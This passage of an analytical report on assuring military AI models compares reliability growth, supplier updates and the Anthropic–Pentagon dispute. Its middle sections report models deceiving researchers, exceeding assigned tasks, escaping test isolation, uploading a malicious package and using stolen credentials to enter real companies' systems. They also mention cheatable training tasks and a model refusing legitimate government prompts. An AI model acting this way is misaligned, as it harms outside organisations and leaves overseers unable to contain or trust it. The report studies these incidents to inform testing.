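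The controls needed a redesign, because more flying could not have solved this. Going from one failure in 400 hours to one in a million hours means a 2,500-fold increase in the interval between failures. With α = 0.4, that would take about 300 million times as many flying hours, even if Duane's relation held that far. According to the British manual, a major redesign requires a new starting point on the growth curve.

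The navy was also finding problems faster than anyone solved them. The list of open airworthiness issues grew from 11 in October 2003 to 37 in November 2004 and 57 in early 2005. In December 2004 the project office expected to resolve the open issues within months, but all 37 from the November list were still open in early 2007.

Shephard Media's *Kaman Helicopters Reaffirms Maritime Helicopter Program Safety and Effectiveness* reports that Kaman defended the helicopter after the audit by pointing to its distinguished record in the US Navy. That record was good evidence about the basic aircraft but almost none about the new computer. The design could be made to work, since New Zealand bought ten of the rejected helicopters in 2013 and put them into service after further work. But Australia had turned a well-used foreign helicopter into a new one with a fleet of 11, so its foreign origin helped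 very little.

### What civilian use does for a model

Suppose the public gives a leading commercial model 100 million tasks a day, and a home-trained military model gets 10,000. Over the same period, the commercial model gets 10,000 times as much use. If both started out equally reliable and α = 0.4, the commercial model would then go about 40 times as long between failures.

This calculation favours the commercial model too much. Duane's figures came from machinery, and there is no good reason to expect the same α for a model, because its developer cannot replace one faulty part and leave the rest unchanged. Each new generation of a model is also a major redesign. Even for hardware, the National Academies advise against using growth curves to predict reliability without validating them first, and they doubt that validation would support forecasts beyond the very near future.

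They also stress that reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use. If engineers test a machine in the cold, fix what breaks and then test it in the heat, it may fail more often than before. Traditional software behaves the same way each time in the same situation, so repeating an input that works reveals nothing new. Language models' answers vary more, but the variety of inputs still matters more than the number, so ten million requests for recipes won't show whether a model can recognise a mobile missile launcher under netting.

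An officer who asks a model to summarise a logistics report, translate a manual or correct a program is using it much as an office worker would, and benefits when office workers report faults. Civilian use provides almost no relevant experience for choosing targets or judging whether an intercepted message is genuine. Civilian users also notice obvious faults, such as an answer that stops halfway, more readily than a wrong but plausible date, which few people check.

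The military version may also differ from the public one. A ministry may ask the developer to remove refusals that get in soldiers' way, or to compress the model to run in a vehicle. It may also keep an old version on a closed network while the public moves on to newer ones. The more the military version differs from the public one, the closer the ministry comes to Australia's position with the Seasprite.

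### What leading developers catch before release

Developers can find faults in a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the American company checks its models in stages. During research, it keeps a new model in an isolated computing environment. When staff begin to use the model, the company tests its *alignment* (whether it behaves as its developers and users intend) and monitors it closely. Before public release, it adds protections against misuse.

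These checks can change what the company sells. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This ability meant that the model needed stronger safeguards for release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company dropped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

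This decision was easier for OpenAI than it would be for some developers, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep selling it. A national developer with one large model and a defence ministry waiting for it would be closer to the position of the British officials who had nothing to replace Ajax.

### What they missed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during internal hacking tests. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that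 isolation alone could not contain such capable models, and OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth case that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

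In its fuller assessment that September, Anthropic explained how the four cases happened. An outside partner had built exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

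Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted an attack because the company shared its name with the fictional target. Another model stopped as soon as it recognised that its surroundings were real, but carried on in most reruns.

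Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its testers had never tried a hacking exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. They have since added one. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation.

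The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where customers do not ask for cyberattacks and the released models have extra safeguards. This is less reassuring for a defence ministry, because a cyber command might well order an attack, with the safeguards off, on one permitted target in a network full of forbidden ones. The command would need a model that stays within its orders for many hours, and the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

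Large developers can put a lot of effort into finding and correcting such problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in April, before it discovered the incidents, the company froze changes to its training exercises for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises, such as tasks that a model could cheat on. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which a start-up with 200 employees could not do. Even so, the company had been checking only a sample of the records from most tests, generally after the fact.

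### Safety tests and safety engineering

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies use the language of safety engineering without its discipline. In nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed keeping the risk to the public at about the level of everyday risks, or one death per 10,000 people a year. Engineers then had to show that a plant stayed below a limit. AI companies test for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but there is no agreed limit on how often a model may fail in a given military role. The paper argues that leaving that decision to the companies, under pressure from an arms race with China, will produce weapons that are less safe and easier for an enemy to exploit.

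Four failures in 1,600 hours grounded the Seasprite helicopter because the limit, set beforehand, was one in a million. Without that limit, officials might have argued indefinitely about whether four failures were too many. A defence ministry that learns that a model misbehaved in 30 per cent of simulated hacking exercises has no comparable limit to judge that result against.

OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should eventually make structured arguments for safety, as in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult. The tests still have some military value without an agreed limit, because a ministry would want to know if a model had deceived its testers, whatever rate of deception it might eventually tolerate. The criticism also applies to national developers, whose models are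 no easier to measure.

### Mistral, Cohere and the Korean and Indian developers

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish how they would assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. They included France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere, and South Korea's Naver and Samsung, but no Indian company.

Naver published its framework the following month and committed to assessing its most capable systems every three months. Cohere's framework, from February 2025, deals mainly with harms likely in business use. LG AI Research, another Korean developer, has tested its K-EXAONE model on safety questions that include subjects particularly sensitive in Korea, which an American developer might well overlook. When the Indian company Sarvam released Sarvam-M in 2025, it emphasised results in Indian languages, mathematics and programming. Staff numbers are a poor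 guide to how much testing these companies do, because developers define safety work differently and seldom publish comparable figures.

Outside assessments of Mistral have been unfavourable. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated six developers on risk management in 2024 and placed Mistral near the bottom, although none of the six did well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university project that scores how much developers disclose, gave Mistral 18 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 55 in 2024. IBM came top with 95, but that does not mean its models are the safest. Both assessments relied heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly but discloses nothing would score badly.

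In May 2025 the American security company Enkrypt AI reported that, in its tests, two of Mistral's models were 18 to 40 times as likely as leading American ones to give dangerous information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. The result suggests that Mistral had put less work into making its models refuse such requests at the time. Refusals matter less to an army than to a school, however, and the result is little evidence of how well the models would do at military tasks such as telling a tank from a lorry.

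Small developers have fewer resources. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, argues that Australia has plenty of AI expertise but lacks the data, money and computing power to build a world-class general model. It adds that taxpayers might have to keep supporting any company that built one. Such a company would also start with few users and little money to pay people to look for faults those users missed.

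### Tested less, or published less?

A buyer who compares models by their number of published faults could easily choose the wrong one. Suppose one model has 100 serious faults, of which its developer finds 80 and publishes 40. Another has 200, of which its developer finds 20 and publishes 10. The second model looks better because it has a quarter as many published faults, but if both developers fix every fault they find, it will have 180 left and the first will have 20.

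Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents are therefore weak evidence that their models are worse than a national developer's. Both companies ran difficult hacking tests and then searched the records, and a company that does neither will have nothing to disclose. But the incidents are not evidence that the American models are better, either. Anthropic found its cases months after some of them had happened, and it looked only because of a competitor's announcement.

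A company may publish no reports on its safety testing because it is small and has no time to write them, because a military customer has forbidden it to publish them, or because it has done very little testing. A ministry can find out how much testing took place by asking for the test records before it signs a contract, including the failures and what the developer did about them. If the company can't produce any records, the ministry should assume that the tests did not take place and budget for its own.

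Leading developers have started to let outsiders examine their work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic has given METR access to its records and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate the incidents. A government that supports a national developer could make similar access a condition of funding. The outsiders would have a much smaller company to examine, but they would probably need security clearance to see any military work.

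### When a less tested model is good enough

A model that sorts photographs into ten types of vehicle cannot upload anything to the internet, carry out a plan or deceive anybody in conversation, so its developer can leave out most of the tests that leading companies run on general models. The ministry would know what kind of error to measure, but it would have to measure those errors very carefully if the model's answers guide a weapon, because mistakes could then get people killed.

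A general model that acts by itself is much harder to test, partly because small error rates add up. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of going seriously wrong, a task of 200 steps has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one such mistake. Testing long tasks also takes more time. A computer can run the vehicle model on 3,000 photographs in minutes, and if the model makes no mistakes, that is enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. Running 3,000 trials of a model that works alone for ten hours at a time takes 30,000 hours, and somebody has to work out what the model did in each trial.

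A ministry therefore has less to lose by choosing a little-used domestic model for a narrow job than for a general assistant, where a foreign competitor may already have received years of relevant complaints. It can also gain experience with the narrow model fairly quickly. A brigade that flies 20 drones for five hours a day accumulates 1,000 flying hours in ten days, in conditions much closer to war than those in an office. In the British manual's example, 1,000 hours were enough to make a machine ten times as reliable, provided that its engineers fixed faults as vigorously as the crews found them.

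## Who controls changes after delivery, and how users' reports reach developers

When crews find faults in a model, the model they use improves only if somebody corrects it and sends them the new version. But the new version is not the one that passed the tests. A test result applies to a particular version, used in a particular way against a particular opponent, and can become out of date if any of these changes.

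An opponent can make a delivered system less effective without anyone changing the system itself. Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukrainian forces first used it. Daniel Patt, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that the figure fell to 6 per cent within six weeks as Russian forces learned to jam the shell's navigation.

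An update that improves a model overall can make it more dangerous for a while. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 3,000 test images wrong. The new version corrects 50 of those mistakes but makes 30 new ones, so it gets 70 wrong. Crews have learned where the old version fails and check its answers there, but they have no reason to check the images it used to get right. The ministry therefore has to compare the two versions image by image and tell crews what has changed. Moving an unchanged model to a new camera or a snowier country calls for the same comparison.

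### One update, from the crew to the developer and back

Suppose drone crews notice their model missing vehicles under a new kind of netting. Somebody has to collect the footage, mark the hidden vehicles and send it to the developer, who fine-tunes the model. The ministry's testers then repeat all the old tests and try the model on new images that the developer has not seen, before technicians load the new version onto the drones. The number of days in this table is invented.

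| Step | Home supplier | Foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Crews report the fault and staff label the footage | 3 | 3 |
| The ministry clears the footage for release | 1 | 10 |
| The developer finds time for the work | 1 | 15 |
| The developer fine-tunes and tests the model | 5 | 5 |
| The supplier's government licenses the update | 0 | 10 |
| The ministry's testers check it | 4 | 4 |
| Technicians load it onto the drones | 2 | 2 |
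| Total | 16 | 49 |

The home supplier is 33 days faster, and the whole difference comes from permissions and waiting. A foreign company with a standing export licence and security-cleared engineers at the ministry could save most of those days. A domestic company that earns most of its money from banks could lose that advantage. A domestic firm that has fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model can usually make this correction as fast as one that trained its own. A remote service could be the fastest, because the supplier can change the model for every customer overnight, but the crews would then see the update before the ministry's testers did.

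Testing takes four days in both columns. An impatient commander will want to cut that time, because the ministry can do so without asking the developer or a foreign government.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of how the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's model, and how the model was updated. Anthropic could not patch a model like ordinary software and had to train a new one to replace it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested each new model's security and gave it prompts that imitated real work. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Once a model was in place, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what users asked it.

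This arrangement protected the Pentagon from untested changes, but it meant that Anthropic knew about a fault only if a customer reported it. The order mentions one such report. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. After hearing about this, Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix it. But a plausible wrong answer may go unreported, even if the user and the developer are in the same country.

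### Three home programmes that changed quickly

The strongest historical case for home production comes from programmes where users and engineers worked closely together, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets. The state-owned company Rafael began developing it in 2007, and it made its first interception in April 2011. The haste weakened supervision. Israel's State Comptroller found that the head of military research had ordered development before the responsible authorities approved it. In November 2012 the military put a fifth battery into service near Tel Aviv about two months early, and it shot down a rocket within hours.

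Rafael's engineers could then learn from thousands of real attacks. The Israeli military reported that Iron Dome stopped about 85 per cent of the rockets it engaged in 2012 and about 90 per cent in 2014. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied videos of the interceptions and thought the true rate in 2012 was far lower. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian researcher, used casualty and damage data to estimate that Iron Dome destroyed less than a third of threatening rockets in 2012 but 59 to 75 per cent in 2014. If Armstrong is right, the system improved far more between the two wars than the official figures suggest.

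Ukraine's drone makers get reports from the front every day. Hundreds of firms compete, many of them small, and some repair and alter drones in workshops close to the fighting. When Russian forces jam one radio frequency, the makers change to another. Since 2025 crews have earned points for strikes they can prove on video, and their units spend these points on equipment in a government online market. A maker whose drones stop working therefore loses orders quickly.

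A prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 and another Gripen crashed in 1993, both because of the way the pilot and the flight-control software reacted to each other. Saab, its maker, corrected the software, with an American company's help after the first crash. On the current version, the Gripen E, Saab separates the software that keeps the aircraft in the air from the software for sensors, weapons and tactics, so engineers can change the tactics without having to prove again that the aircraft will fly. In 2025 Saab and the German firm Helsing used this design to let an AI program fly a Gripen E in practice combat, with a pilot on board. The Gripen E still arrived years later than planned, even though its design makes updates easier.

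| Programme | Competition | Exports | Combat data | Foreign contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome | Little after Rafael won | Few in the early years | Thousands of rockets | American money from 2011 |
| Ukrainian drones | Hundreds of firms | Very few during the war | Daily | Many Chinese parts |
| Gripen | No domestic rival | Several countries | Very little | American engine, German AI program |

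All three programmes were domestic, but their success alone cannot show that being domestic was the cause. Competition does not explain Iron Dome's success, and combat data do not explain the Gripen's. In both wartime programmes, engineers heard about failures quickly and had a strong reason to fix them. Ajax was also domestic, but programme staff dismissed the crews' complaints as "anecdotal".

A foreign company can also learn from users. The American drone maker Skydio admitted that its early drones did badly in Ukraine, where they could not cope with jamming. Its staff travelled there more than a dozen times and used what they heard when designing the next model. But learning from users is easier for a domestic company. Rafael's headquarters are near Haifa, which Hezbollah's rockets hit in 2006, so its engineers probably understood the problem without having to travel. A domestic company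 can also get footage of an attack without sending it across a border, and is less likely to have a more important customer. In peacetime, a ministry would still be close to its developers, but it would not see failures every day and would have to get its reports from exercises.

### What Britain can change on its F-35s

Britain's F-35 fighters show that even a favoured customer has limited control over an imported aircraft. Britain committed $2 billion to the American-led programme in 2001, which gave it a quarter of the votes on design and development. It now pays 4.6 per cent of the shared costs, while the United States pays 81.9 per cent. The National Audit Office's *The UK’s F-35 capability* (2025) found that the early payment also secured what the ministry calls "freedom of action", the ability to use the aircraft when and where it chooses. Britain trains its own pilots and engineers.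 It also programmes its own *mission data*, the files that prepare the aircraft for a particular mission, in a laboratory it shares with Australia and Canada on an American air base in Florida.

Britain depends on the joint programme for spare parts and upgrades, including fitting new weapons. In July 2025, the auditors found long delays, though not all came from abroad.

| What Britain is waiting for | Original date | Date expected in 2025 | Main causes |
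|---|---|---|---|
| Block 4, a package of new software, electronics and weapons | 2022 | 2033 | Technical problems and growing demands in the joint programme |
| Meteor, a British-developed air-to-air missile | December 2024 | Early 2030s | Low priority in the joint programme |
| Spear 3, a British-developed missile for ground targets | December 2024 | Early 2030s | The supplier's poor performance and a contract that did not prioritise delivery |
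| A facility to check that the aircraft are still stealthy | 2021 | 2030s | British budget cuts |

The last of these matters most for assurance. An F-35's stealth can wear away, and Britain needs the facility to confirm that its aircraft are still hard to detect on radar. The ministry stopped construction in 2021 to save £82 million over the next few years, although the auditors calculated that this would cost £16 million more in the long run. It planned to send two aircraft a year to a similar facility in Italy instead. Britain cut its own means of testing to balance a budget, not because a foreign government prevented construction, and it might cut the evaluation of a home-trained model for the same reason.

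Availability was poor for both foreign and British reasons. In 2024 the fleet reached about half of the ministry's target for aircraft able to fly at least one type of mission, and about a third of its target for aircraft able to fly them all. Spare parts were short everywhere, but in the winter of 2024–25 British aircraft were able to fly at least one type of mission only about three fifths as often as the worldwide fleet of the same model. Britain had too few engineers, partly because it had planned for 12 per aircraft without allowing for leave, illness or guard duty.

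The programme's maintenance software shows how slowly users' reports can lead to changes. British engineers told the auditors that it had improved but still logged them out several times a day. American forces found it so unhelpful that they kept separate records. The programme planned to replace it but had not set a date, so even American users were still waiting, although they had most of the influence and a domestic supplier.

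The best-known figures in the audit are two estimates of the fleet's lifetime cost, £18.76 billion and £71 billion. They differ because they cover different fleets, periods and costs, not because of an overrun. The ministry's public figure of £18.76 billion covered 48 aircraft until 2048, although its policy was to buy 138 and fly them until 2069. When the auditors asked about the larger fleet, the ministry estimated just under £57 billion. It called this estimate pessimistic and had not had it independently checked. The auditors added £14 billion for people, fuel, buildings and other costs the ministry had left out. The smaller figure is still misleading, because Parliament could not have learned from it what the government's policy would cost.

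For that money Britain gets an aircraft that the auditors judged significantly superior to any it had flown before, and that it could hardly have built alone. British firms also make at least 15 per cent of every F-35 by value. Israel has secured more freedom to change its F-35s, including the right to install Israeli electronics and weapons, so the limits on what a buyer can change depend on bargaining as well as on where the aircraft comes from.

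An AI model's instructions and reference documents are roughly comparable to the F-35's mission data. A ministry that imports a closed model can usually supply its own, but it has to wait for the developer to change the weights. With an open-weight model, it can change the weights too, whereas no F-35 customer can change the aircraft's core software.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has the kind of domestic AI suppliers that other governments want, but in 2026 it fell out with one of them, Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

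That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that the armed forces, not a supplier, decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. A commander could not sensibly depend on that call in the middle of an operation. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

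On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

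The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. A month later a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second label, which rests on a different law. That label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

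Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November), Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

Much of the case concerned changes after delivery. In the memo justifying the label, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company had no means of doing so, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hidden. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model before delivery, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Both findings can be true, because a supplier that cannot change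 a model after delivery has still decided what the model will refuse. The buyer therefore has to look for those refusals before acceptance.

Both sides have a good argument about what a supplier owes its customer. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gives the Pentagon's side, arguing that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. On the other side, a developer's warning that its model is not ready for a task is valuable evidence, and companies may stop giving such warnings if they expect punishment. Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop that 17 former officials from both parties warned the appeals court in October that its ruling threatens all defence contractors. A supplier could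 also give the warning without a contractual ban, but it would then have no say if the military ignored it.

Replacing Claude took more than seven months, even with several strong American rivals available. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon finished around the start of October, missing its original deadline because Claude was part of so many systems. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither speed nor popularity shows how often the replacements are wrong.

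### An argument for other governments

Foreign governments had begun to seek AI of their own before this dispute became public. South Korea's main defence think tank made its case for sovereign AI in November 2025, and France reached its agreement with Mistral the next month. The dispute gives supporters of these policies a good example. If the American government can order its own military to drop an American model within months, an ally that depends on the same model has even less say. Hegseth's order did not exempt foreign contractors. As written, it would have forced a European arms company that sells to the Pentagon to stop doing business with Anthropic, whatever the company's own government wanted.

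The example also weakens the case for relying on a national developer. Anthropic is a domestic supplier for the Pentagon, yet it set limits that its government would not accept. A French or Korean developer could do the same. A government does have more power over a company under its own laws, and the US could not threaten a foreign supplier with the Defense Production Act as it did Anthropic. But legally compelling a company to deliver a model does not ensure that its engineers will respond quickly to complaints about it.

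### Models that can be replaced

One remedy is to design military systems so that no single model is essential. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose such a design in response to the Anthropic dispute. Commercial models would summarise, flag anomalies and suggest options. State-owned software would choose which model gets each task, convert the answers to a common format, apply the military's own rules and keep a record of everything. Nobody could act on an answer without approval from an authorised person. The state would also decide when to accept a new version and could return to the old one. Wei and Shu want buyers to check whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

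The Pentagon would have done badly on that test in February 2026. But the proposal is purely conceptual, with no trial of a working system, and some of its method is secret for commercial reasons. State-owned software that can block a model's bad answers still can't supply a good answer when the model refuses to give one.

A common format can also hide differences between models. Suppose a system shows operators only targets that a model scores at 90 per cent confidence or higher, and with the current model 10 per cent of those targets are wrong. The ministry then swaps in a model with less reliable confidence scores, and 25 per cent are wrong, although every connection works and no error message appears.

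Britain is trying to build something like this with its Sovereign Harness. Under the contract, Arondite will extend Cobalt, a platform that the Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use. The Cabinet Office says the project should increase "strategic autonomy". A second contract, worth £2 million, will give the government access to open-weight models on British computers for 18 months, which should increase its choice of replacement models. Both contracts belong to a £180 million programme in which companies keep the intellectual property they create. That helps Arondite, which has 80 employees, sell its product elsewhere, but it also means Britain could come to depend on Arondite instead of a model supplier.

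Swapping models requires a lot of testing. If a ministry has five models and eight tasks, it has 40 combinations to test, and updating every model monthly means 480 rounds of testing a year. A single model updated every three months would need 32 rounds for the same tasks. Computers can do much of the work, but if each round includes a two-day trial with soldiers, 480 rounds take 960 days of trials. A more realistic plan is to keep two models ready for each task and update them every three months, which takes 64 rounds a year. Leaving the second model untested would reduce testing further, but the ministry would then discover its faults only when the first became unavailable.

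### Freezing a version

The ministry can avoid most of these tests by refusing updates. The weights then stay the same, so the evidence about them keeps some of its value and crews know how the model behaves. But known faults also remain. A model that misses vehicles under a certain netting will go on missing them, and more enemy units will use that netting. An enemy who captures a drone may also be able to copy its model and test camouflage against it as often as they like, so a frozen model becomes easier to fool the longer it is in service.

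Freezing suits a stable task with a careful opponent who rarely gets to see the system, such as watching a harbour in peacetime. It is a poor choice for drones in a war like Ukraine's, but a ministry could still limit an update to two of a brigade's 20 drones and leave the old version on the rest. If each of the two flew five hours a day, they would fly 10 hours a day in total. The ministry would then need 30 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears on average once in 100 flying hours, but only three days for one that appears once in 10.

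A gradual introduction like this catches obvious faults, but testers still have to find the rare ones. It also lets crews return quickly to the old version, provided that version has been kept and still works with the rest of the software. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to switch back without asking the developer or the ministry.
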